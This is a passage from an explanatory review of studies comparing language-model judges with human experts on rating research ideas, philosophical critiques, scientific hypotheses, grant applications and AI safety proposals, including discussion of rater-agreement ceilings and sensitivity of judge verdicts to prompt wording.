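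In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six dimensions without knowing which system had produced them. The experts correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts at 0.59. *InsightPro* does not report whether Astra was compared with each expert separately or with the average of all three. If it was compared with each expert, the two figures are comparable and Astra did slightly better than a typical expert. If it was compared with the average, Astra did worse, because a fourth expert should have correlated with that average at about 0.67, and Astra's 0.59 corresponds to only 0.50 with a single expert. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43, did worse than a typical expert in either case.

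*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the model with individual people. Its 50 participants had graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI. Each participant read two research reports from an automated pipeline and chose the better one. Five participants judged each of the ten pairs of reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched 68% of the participants' choices, while two participants who had read the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

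Averaging doesn't inflate the model's lead here, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the participants' 58%. That 58% is also a low score to beat, since it amounts to a Cohen's kappa of only 0.16 if chance agreement is set at 50%, the rate for coin flips.

The best possible score was also low. Given how often the participants agreed, siding with the majority on all ten pairs would have matched only 36 to 39 of the 50 choices. GPT-5.5 matched 34, which is close to that maximum, but mostly because the participants agreed so little that the maximum itself was low.

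Even a fair comparison of this kind favours a consistent judge. Suppose again that two experts correlate at 0.56, and that a model always gives the same rating to the same item. By the attenuation formula, the model would match each expert at 0.56 if its ratings correlated at only 0.75 with the true scores. It could then agree with the experts as well as they agree with each other and still rate proposals by substantially different criteria. Some of the experts' disagreement is random and would average out in a larger panel, but the model's difference from them would remain.

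On LMCA, the claim failed for GPT-5, the best model of 2025. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated 209 critiques, and Oesterheld's combined loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters, on smaller sets, also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did, with losses of 0.159 and 0.151 compared with the model's 0.204 and 0.211. These comparisons use individual raters, so they avoid the averaging problem. But the raters created the dataset together, and outside experts would probably agree with Cooper less.

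### Nine experts and one prompt

An average agreement figure can also hide large differences between experts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested a model against nine experts separately. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. They had scored the technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage of business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents.

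The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained the proposal and a description of the dimension. The researchers then adapted the model to each expert in three ways: few-shot prompting, fine-tuning, and model editing, which makes a targeted change to the weights that is meant to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The table gives the percentage of scores that matched the expert's exactly. The last column shows how many percentage points the editing result changed when the researchers added the expert's account of their criteria.

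| Expert | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuning | Editing | Change from adding criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 |
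| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 |
| Average | 16.1 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 29.4 | −3.2 |

With the same model and the same prompt, zero-shot accuracy ranged from 2% for expert C to 34% for expert A. A tester who had hired only A would have reported a very different result from one who had hired only C. Some of the gap may come from differences between the proposals, since each expert had a separate test set.

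Few-shot prompting helped with all nine experts, and fine-tuning had the highest average. Editing beat fine-tuning for five experts, but never by more than about five points. For expert D, fine-tuning beat editing by 26 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that editing is enough when an expert already scores much as the model does, and that fine-tuning is needed when the gap is large. Expert C is a partial exception, because editing alone raised the model's accuracy from 2% to 23%.

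In editing, a single example raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and the best result was 25.4%, with six examples. The average gain from a single example ranged from 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which of ten candidates was used.

These low scores probably reflect how the model used the scale as well as how it judged the proposals. Its zero-shot accuracy on innovativeness was 1.2%. Random guessing would do far better on any ordinary rating scale, so the model must have often given scores that the experts rarely gave. It could still have ranked the proposals sensibly, as model A did in the earlier example, but exact-match accuracy doesn't measure ranking, and the study reports no correlations. However, the zero-shot scores were often far off, differing from the expert's by at least two points 54% of the time. Editing reduced this to 42%.

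Adding an expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. With their explanations of example scores added too, accuracy was below the background-only result for seven. Lin and colleagues think that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some answers may have been rationalisations. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers supplied this information through model editing, so their result doesn't show that the same criteria would lower accuracy as a rubric in a prompt, where a model can read and apply them.

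The researchers also found that technical validity, market size and specificity were much easier to match than the other three dimensions. They say this is because a reader can judge the easier ones from the proposal itself. But earlier they list market size among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge and personal judgement. Their explanation may be right for the other dimensions, but for market size it seems to have been fitted to the result.

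When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Taken at face value, they mean that a model that perfectly copied an expert's later judgements would match the earlier ones only 37.5% of the time. The average of 33% after fine-tuning looks much better beside that figure. But none of the experts' scores moved by more than one point, so their inconsistency can't explain why the zero-shot model was so often two or more points away.

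### Error or different standards?

The ceiling formulas treat all disagreement between experts as error around one true score. Lin and colleagues object that experts can apply different but reasonable standards, so there may be no single correct score. They build on work by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators can reflect real differences in interpretation. They also build on work by Aida Davani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that majority voting can erase such differences.

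Discussion is one way to find out whether raters disagree because someone made a mistake or because their standards differ. A rater who misread a critique can correct their score once another rater points out the mistake, but a rater with a different standard has no reason to change theirs. In the LMCA trial, discussion brought the great majority of large disagreements down to 0.3 or less. Many had come from different readings of the text. Large gaps in the correctness scores often arose because a rater had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

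This supports the error view for LMCA, with some reservations. People can give way to a persuasive colleague even when told to change their scores only for good reasons, and these raters had a shared rubric and similar interests. Three large disagreements also remained after the discussion, one each about how to interpret a text, how compelling a thought experiment was, and whether the original position already accounted for the critic's point.

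Another LMCA item shows how standards can differ. The position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. The newborn loses its hearing, but the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people initially find this convincing, although philosophers have raised well-known objections to such views. A rater who judges the critique at face value will score it fairly high, and one who takes those objections into account will score it lower. Neither rater has made a mistake, and averaging their scores would not get closer to a true score.

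Repeat ratings can be used to measure the two kinds of disagreement separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that two experts' ratings correlate at 0.56 with each other, but each expert's ratings correlate at 0.80 with their own from a month earlier. Then 20% of the variance in their ratings is passing error, and another 24% is a stable difference between them. A model that perfectly learned one expert's standard could reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.80}$, or about 0.89, with that expert's ratings. A model that predicted only what the experts have in common could reach about 0.75 with either expert's. The highest possible score depends on whether the model is meant to predict a particular expert's judgement or the judgement the experts share.

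If disagreement is mostly error, a tester should average as many experts as possible and compare the model's score with the ceiling. It is also useful to compare the model with a person. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does this by correlating each rater with the average of all the others. Scoring the model against the same averages, with the same rater left out each time, avoids the problem in the IdeaScientist study. This method needs at least three experts, so that two remain to average when one is left out.

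If experts have different standards, their average score may represent nobody's opinion. Suppose one expert gives a critique 0.2 because of the standard objections to it, and another takes it at face value and gives it 0.8. A model that answers 0.5 has no error against the average, but neither expert would agree with that score. The tester could report the model's agreement with each expert separately, as Lin and colleagues did. They also suggest building systems that represent several expert perspectives. A tester could score such a system by comparing its predicted spread of ratings with the actual spread, but this requires many ratings per item, which few expert datasets have.

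Treating every disagreement as legitimate would make the test too easy. If a model's score counts as acceptable whenever one expert gave a similar score, a bad mistake can pass because of a single careless rating. If one of the experts had praised the critique of premise 1 in the Aunt Dahlia example, that expert would have been wrong. Someone has to look at the reasons behind the scores to distinguish that case from the one about the deaf child.

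A more precise rubric can settle some of these cases in advance. Cooper and colleagues say they may add guidance on how much background knowledge a rater should assume, so that raters know whether to count the standard objections to person-affecting views. A larger share of the remaining disagreement would then be error, and averaging the ratings would make more sense. The model would also need to be given that guidance, or it would be penalised for applying a different standard from the one the experts had chosen.

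## How well do models judge with a plain prompt?

Given only an instruction and a rubric, the best models judge philosophical critiques far better than chance, but below the estimated ceiling. Results on research ideas and grant applications are weaker and more uneven. In one study, a fairly small model agreed with grant reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. In another, nearly every leading model of 2026 was statistically indistinguishable from chance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested models of very different strength on very different material.

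### Philosophical arguments

LMCA provides the clearest record of progress on a single task. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave 42 models the same plain prompt and used weighted pairwise ranking error to measure how well they ordered critiques of the same position. Random scores gave an error of 0.173. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did best with 0.080, a little under half the random error. Older OpenAI models did worse: 0.127 for GPT-4.1, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two small models did no better than random scores.

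Newer and larger models usually did better, although the researchers had worried that training models to please users, or to avoid questioning accepted ideas, might disrupt this pattern. The margins of error were around ±0.02, so the order of neighbouring models means little. GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 0.090, could easily be due to chance.

People appeared to do better still, though the sample was small. On the 52 critiques that several raters discussed at length, the raters' first scores had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. But GPT-5's margin of error was 0.07, about as large as the estimate, and the raters had contributed to the final average.

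"Thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, and most of the changes were well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The plain prompt already asked every model to think step by step, so the comparison measures only the effect of extra thinking. The researchers' best guess was that companies had trained these modes mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the benefit did not carry over to philosophy.

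Those scores are now out of date. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had combined LMCA with a test of logical consistency and DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory, to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each. Random guessing scores 0. As of August 10, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 73.6, give or take 2.1. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91, because noise in the human ratings limits LMCA scores to roughly 85. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off, and the researchers loosely expected the best models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

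The index also implies that Opus 5 scored at least 56 on LMCA, which means a correlation with the experts of at least 0.56. Perfect results on the other two tests would contribute 40 points, so at least 33.6 points must come from LMCA, which has a weight of 0.6. The true figure is probably higher, because the best scores on the consistency test were also well below perfect.

A model's general ability was a less reliable guide to its score on this index in 2026 than a year earlier. Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but not on this one, even though the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused a question. The Google and Meta models that did best on other benchmarks also each scored lower on this index than another model from the same company.

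### Scientific hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, ran a much larger comparison on a different kind of judgement. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before publication), mostly in biology or medicine. A model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses from each paper. The researchers then showed 26 models only the puzzle and the background and asked them to propose hypotheses.

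Authors who agreed to take part received five of these hypotheses about their own paper. They rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Authors know the puzzle better than almost anyone, so these ratings are unusually well informed. They also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their scores.

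The researchers gave the same rubric and scale to three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web before answering. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. The o4-mini judge did best, and the models matched the scientists most closely on probability of being true.

Two changes to the prompt helped only a little. In one, the researchers instructed the models to judge as a particular scientist, using a persona built from that scientist's own ideas. Personas improved agreement in most settings, but the gain was not significant for the searching model, and they could make judgements of novelty worse. In the other, the researchers explicitly encouraged the models to use extreme scores. The models' scores had clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists marked weak ideas harshly. The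 encouragement increased the standard deviation of the models' scores by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

The model judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average of 7.30 against 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 against 4.36. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, and it may well be one. But the scientists rated only AI-written hypotheses, so we don't know how they would have compared the two. The survey's one related result is that scientists found an AI hypothesis less novel the more it resembled their own. This is unsurprising, since they had already thought of something similar, and it doesn't show whether an outside expert would agree with the models.

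To compare more methods, the researchers turned the ratings into 5,000 pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist and asked which one the scientist had scored higher. Choices inferred from the searching model's separate scores were right 43% of the time on novelty, 41% on feasibility and 55% on probability. The results below 50% are probably due to the model often giving both hypotheses the same score, which can't match a scientist's preference for one, rather than to it ranking them backwards. When the researchers instead showed model judges both hypotheses and asked them to choose, accuracy was between 53% and 61%.

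Qwen3-14B, a small model, did better than the prompted judges after it was fine-tuned on the scientists' preferences. The version for biology reached 69% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. These results aren't evidence about plain prompts, but they show that the scientists' preferences are at least this predictable, so noise in the ratings can't fully explain why the prompted judges did so poorly.

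Bao and colleagues also report that the trained model exceeded the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61%. That figure comes from 26,731 conference submissions, where independent reviewers scored other people's papers. Predicting which of two hypotheses an author prefers is a different and possibly easier task, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the model judges better than a scientist would.

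### Research proposals

A research proposal contains a hypothesis, which may be a single sentence, and also explains what the researchers would do. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 comparisons in which 105 computer scientists judged pairs of AI-written proposals. The proposals in each pair came from different AI systems that had read the same titles and abstracts. Without knowing which systems had written them, the experts could choose either proposal, call a tie or reject both.

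The researchers then asked 14 models to predict the experts' choices, giving half credit where the expert had called a tie. On overall quality, accuracy ranged from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, against about 50.6% for random guessing. Twelve of the 14 models scored below 66%. Feasibility was the hardest dimension to judge, with only three models above 60%. Writing good proposals and recognising them were rather different skills. GPT-5.1 wrote the proposals that experts liked best but came ninth as a judge, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, came tenth of 24 systems as a writer.

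It is unclear whether the best model judges predicted an expert's choice better than a second expert would have. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, which is lower than the models' figure. Both figures give half credit for ties. However, Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the experts agreed much more closely than the 56.8% figure implies. If they had chosen between just two equally common answers, 56.8% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.14.

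*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, reports much worse results with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

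Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Even Fable 5's score may be partly luck, because it is the highest of 19 noisy scores. If 19 models had each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% between a third and a half of the time. The researchers averaged over two prompts and both orders, which makes such luck somewhat less likely. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence that it was not guessing. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest when it compared pairs, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

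These prompts included the rubric the human researchers had used. Baig and colleagues use "zero-shot" only for a prompt without the rubric, and Fable 5 got only 46% with that prompt.

One task-specific cause of the low scores was that models focused on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, even though the rubric told them not to. Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to questions such as how to test defences against attacks nobody has designed yet. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well they answered it. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

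### Grant applications

Funders rarely let outsiders see rejected applications, so few studies examine how models score them. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues obtained 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and physical sciences. They had only the vision and approach sections of each application. The funder allowed access only in a secure environment without an internet connection, so they had to use small and medium-sized models with downloadable weights.

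The ten prompts combined a long and a short instruction, both based on the funder's published criteria, with five wordings of the request. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best when its ten scores for each application were averaged. These averages had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. Rank correlation compares only the order of the applications. The correlation between two reviewers was 0.24, so the model agreed with a reviewer slightly less than another reviewer would have. The gap was small partly because the reviewers agreed so little with each other.

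A panel then considered the applications that had passed the first round. Panel members' initial scores correlated at 0.38 with each other and at only 0.14 with Gemma's. Some of the agreement among panel members must come from having read the same reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores. Gemma had not seen those reviews.

Thelwall and colleagues estimate that the model would agree with the reviewers' average on which of two funding applications is better 57% to 61% of the time. They think this is too low for the model to replace the final panel, but that it might help find the weakest applications or replace one of several reviewers. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses language models to identify applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people check the results.

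Thelwall and Ulf Sandström had earlier tested models on 142 Swedish applications for medical fellowships from 1994, released through a freedom of information request. Gemma 3 27B's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it was given only the title and summary, and at 0.24 when it was given the full text. Three other models also did worse with the full text, and one did equally well with both. The sample is too small to trust any one of these figures, but no model did better with the full text. The texts were scanned from print and partly translated from Swedish, so errors in the longer versions may have lowered the correlations.

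### High marks in a narrow range

Models in several of these studies gave higher marks than experts and used less of the scale. In one of the engineering calls, reviewers gave applications an average of 4.37 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma 3 27B's scores, each an average of ten, had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Averaging removes some of the variation, but nearly every model and prompt in the study showed the same pattern. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B also overrated weak philosophical critiques.

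Leniency matters for a fixed cut-off but not for ranking, as the comparison of models A and B showed. A funder who rejected every application scoring below 4 would reject many using the reviewers' scores but hardly any using Gemma's.

Bunched scores can't fully explain the results on scientific hypotheses, although Bao and colleagues call them the main failure. A narrower range does harm here only if a model slightly prefers one hypothesis but rounds both scores to the same number, such as 7. Direct comparison avoids that problem, and the judges still agreed with the scientists on only 53% to 61% of pairs.

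Averaging several runs can also recover differences lost to rounding. If a model gives one application scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the averages of 4.0 and 4.2 suggest a slight preference for the second. Thelwall and colleagues used this method, which is one reason their model could produce a usable ranking from such similar scores.

The LMCA results from 2025 suggest that the abilities to rank and to use a scale can develop separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (a ranking error of 0.118 against 0.143), but did worse on the combined loss, which compares the actual scores on all dimensions (0.375 against 0.318). Judged by the combined loss alone, the newer model would have seemed a poorer judge of arguments.

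### Why do the results differ so much?

The table shows the best plain-prompt result in each study. The measures differ, so the results can't be ranked against each other directly.

| Study | Items | Best judge | Result | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, 2025 | Critiques of arguments | GPT-5 | Ranking error 0.080 | 0.173 | 0.007 to 0.024 on a small subset |
| Bao and colleagues | Scientific hypotheses | o4-mini with web search | Correlation up to 0.35 | 0 | Unknown |
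| Chen and colleagues | Computer science proposals | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.6% of choices | 50.6% | 56.8%, but hard to interpret |
| Baig and colleagues | AI safety proposals | Claude Fable 5 | 60% of choices | 50% | 77% |
| Thelwall and colleagues | Grant applications | Gemma 3 27B | Correlation 0.19 with one reviewer | 0 | 0.24 |

Results vary partly because some models are stronger than others. LMCA tests this well because it changed the model but kept the items, prompt and measure the same. Gemma 3 27B, the best judge of grant applications, had an LMCA ranking error of 0.163 in 2025, barely better than random scores. Two of the models used to judge scientific hypotheses fell between Gemma and GPT-5, with errors of 0.104 for o4-mini and 0.118 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weak results on grants and hypotheses therefore came from models that were also well behind GPT-5 at judging arguments. In the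 InsightPro study, too, GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts on research ideas more closely than the smaller Qwen3.8-27B did. A current frontier model would probably do better than Gemma on the British applications.

Some of the strongest models of 2026 were near chance on AI safety proposals, so weak models can't explain the results. Small differences in quality can't explain them either, at least as the experts saw them, because the benchmark includes only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. When Baig and colleagues required a gap of two points instead of one, agreement with other researchers rose from 68% to 83% among confident judgements of proposals for the same question.

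A better explanation may be that the proposals differed little in ways a model can detect. The same model wrote all of them, and the researchers had used Opus 4.6 as a grader to select the best candidates at several stages. Before any person read the proposals, this selection had removed most of those that a model judge could easily recognise as weak. The remaining differences in quality were largely ones that Opus 4.6 had missed, and other models may well miss them too.

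The proposals in Ideation Arena had not been selected this way, and they came from 24 systems of very different quality. By the Elo formula, experts should prefer a proposal from the top system to one from the bottom system about 97% of the time. The weakest systems often produced something closer to an abstract than a proposal, with generic terms and no concrete method. A judge could get many pairs involving these systems right by picking the more complete proposal. Chen and colleagues could test this explanation on their existing data by checking whether the models' accuracy falls when the two systems have similar ratings. If it falls close to 50%, the overall accuracy of 72.6% comes mostly from easy pairs.

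Results also depend on whether a model is compared with individual or average ratings. In the grant study, the same Gemma scores correlated at 0.19 with individual ratings and 0.26 with average ratings. Noise in the ratings also limits how well any judge can do. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, a perfect judge would correlate with one of them at about 0.49, so Gemma reached roughly 40% of the maximum. Opus 5 reached at least 66% of the estimated maximum on LMCA, so correcting for noise narrows the difference between the two results but doesn't remove it. The same correction isn't possible for the hypotheses, because Bao and colleagues took their figure for human agreement from conference reviews. The hypotheses' authors may also have known things that no judge could learn from the prompt, such as early results from their own laboratory.

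The hardest explanation to test is how easily a judge can check an answer. The strongest evidence for it comes from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions, such as what to do when someone can reliably predict your choice. According to Epoch AI, these questions have objectively correct answers, and guessing would score 40%. Fable 5 got 98% right, while the best models remained well below the ceiling on LMCA, which covers decision theory among other subjects. However, this gap may also arise because choosing from a list is a different task from rating an argument, or because companies have trained their models on more problems like DTBench's.

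Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems, but their results are mixed. In Ideation Arena, models agreed with experts least on feasibility, even though feasibility seems easier to check than novelty, since someone can eventually try the project. Agreement may depend on whether a judge can check the answer from the text alone. A careful reader can find the flaw in the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise just by reading it, but whether an experiment will work often depends on equipment, data and past failures that the proposal doesn't mention. Lin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why some ratings of business proposals were easier to match than others. To test this explanation properly, researchers would need the same experts and models to judge the same proposals both with and without the missing background.

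## How much do verdicts change when the instruction is reworded?

The scores in the last section depend partly on the wording of the prompts. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's verdicts change when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. Thelwall and colleagues tried five wordings of their request to score grant applications, but Cooper and colleagues gave every model the same plain prompt in 2025. If an equivalent wording would have produced different verdicts, part of a score reflects the wording rather than the model's judgement.

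In the most careful measurement so far, rewording the instruction changed more verdicts than repeating it word for word did. The difference was about 3 to 6 items in every hundred for yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two texts, and about 18 in every hundred for ratings on a five-point scale. Earlier research reported far larger effects, but much of their size came from how the researchers scored the answers.

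### Early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of their prompts, for example by putting a label in capitals or changing the punctuation between a label and its text. For each of 53 classification tasks, they sampled ten layouts and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. With LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model from Meta, the gap reached 76 percentage points.

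That figure is the most extreme of many. The median spread was 7.5 points, which is still enough to reorder models of similar ability. The prompts also contained one or five solved examples, so these were few-shot results, and the layout of the examples varied too.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using well over a hundred paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

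The T0pp example is also an extreme case, because the researchers picked the two wordings whose rankings differed most. They tried each wording on only 100 items, so models with similar accuracy could easily have swapped ranks by chance. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because performance differed significantly between wordings on 21 of the 25 tasks with the largest sets of paraphrases.

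### Was the scoring at fault?

Both studies scored answers rigidly. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked which of the permitted answers the model assigned the highest probability, without letting it answer freely. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on many of their tasks. Under exact matching, a model that writes "The answer is B" gets no credit if the key contains only "B". If one wording leads to short answers and another to full sentences, the model's score can drop sharply even though it picks the same options.

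Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that the scoring method explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared two ways of scoring. One was the conventional method for each benchmark, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or extracting the answer with a program. The other used a second model to check whether the response matched the correct answer, given the question.

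On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to about half a percentage point when the second model did the scoring. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

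The conventional scoring program for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, already recognises different ways of writing the same expression. On MATH, the rank correlation was 0.96 under both methods, which suggests that rigid matching caused the trouble on other datasets.

The objection is strong for easy questions but weaker for hard ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the rank correlation among the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark. The model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

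The result doesn't carry over directly to judgements without an answer key. The other three benchmarks covered questions about stories, mathematics and short factual questions, so all six had correct answers. The scoring model could see those answers and only had to decide whether two responses meant the same thing. A model judging a philosophical critique has no correct answer to compare it with. The researchers also reworded only the questions, not the scoring model's instruction, so they did not test whether a judge's verdicts change when its instruction is reworded.

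Their warning still applies to judges whose output a program can't read. One judge discussed below seemed very sensitive to wording, but much of the apparent change in its verdicts came from answers in the wrong format.

### Measuring a judge against its own noise

A judge's verdict can change between runs even when the instruction stays the same, so counting how often two wordings produce different verdicts doesn't by itself show the effect of rewording. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test unchanged. Even at temperature zero, the outcome changed between a win, a loss and a tie on 21.2% of the prompts.

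Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, dealt with this by measuring both kinds of change. They collected 880 items that people had already labelled, and tested 25 model judges on four tasks. For each item, the procedure was as follows:

1. Give the judge the item with wording A and record its verdict.
2. Give it exactly the same prompt again.
3. Give it the same item with wording B.
4. Repeat the prompt with wording B.

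The researchers then calculated two agreement rates. $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items on which the judge gave the same verdict under both wordings (JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score). $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share on which it gave the same verdict when the wording stayed the same. The cost of rewording is the difference:

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

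Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 under two wordings of the instruction. It gave 198 of them (79.2%) the same rating under both. When the wording stayed the same, it repeated its rating 99.8% of the time, a difference of 20.6 percentage points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.8). Almost all of the changes in rating were therefore due to the new wording.

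The table shows the average over judges for each task. It leaves out judges whose verdicts were too noisy to interpret on that task.

| Task | Form of the verdict | Items | Judges | Average $\Delta\text{JSS}$ | Clearly beyond 0.02 with judges grouped by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | Rating from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Is this statement accurate? | Yes or no | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
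| Which response is better? | A or B | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | No |

The last column uses the researchers' threshold for an effect that matters in practice, which is two extra changed verdicts per hundred items. This threshold is a reasonable convention, but they chose it after seeing the first judge's results.

The analysis grouped judges by vendor because models from the same company are not independent evidence. Seven of the 25 came from Alibaba and probably shared much of their training data. If that data made all seven sensitive to a phrase, treating them as separate evidence would count the same quirk seven times. All four tasks passed the threshold before grouping. Grouping made the margins of error 1.4 to 1.6 times wider, and only coherence and factual accuracy still passed. Preference narrowly missed, and the evidence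 for an effect of practical size on relevance was weak.

An earlier version of JudgeSense did not take this precaution. It used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge, but only because the three judges resembled each other. With judges from eight vendors, the task and the choice of judge mattered about equally, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the claim.

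Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge with the format problem. Its score on the relevance task seemed to fall by 0.158 when the wording changed. But the program couldn't read 33% of its answers under one set of wordings and 12% under the other, and counted each unreadable answer as a disagreement. Two of the five relevance wordings didn't tell the judge to answer with only a letter. This is the kind of mistake Hua and colleagues described, and the researchers excluded the result from their average.

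### Why a noisy judge can look stable

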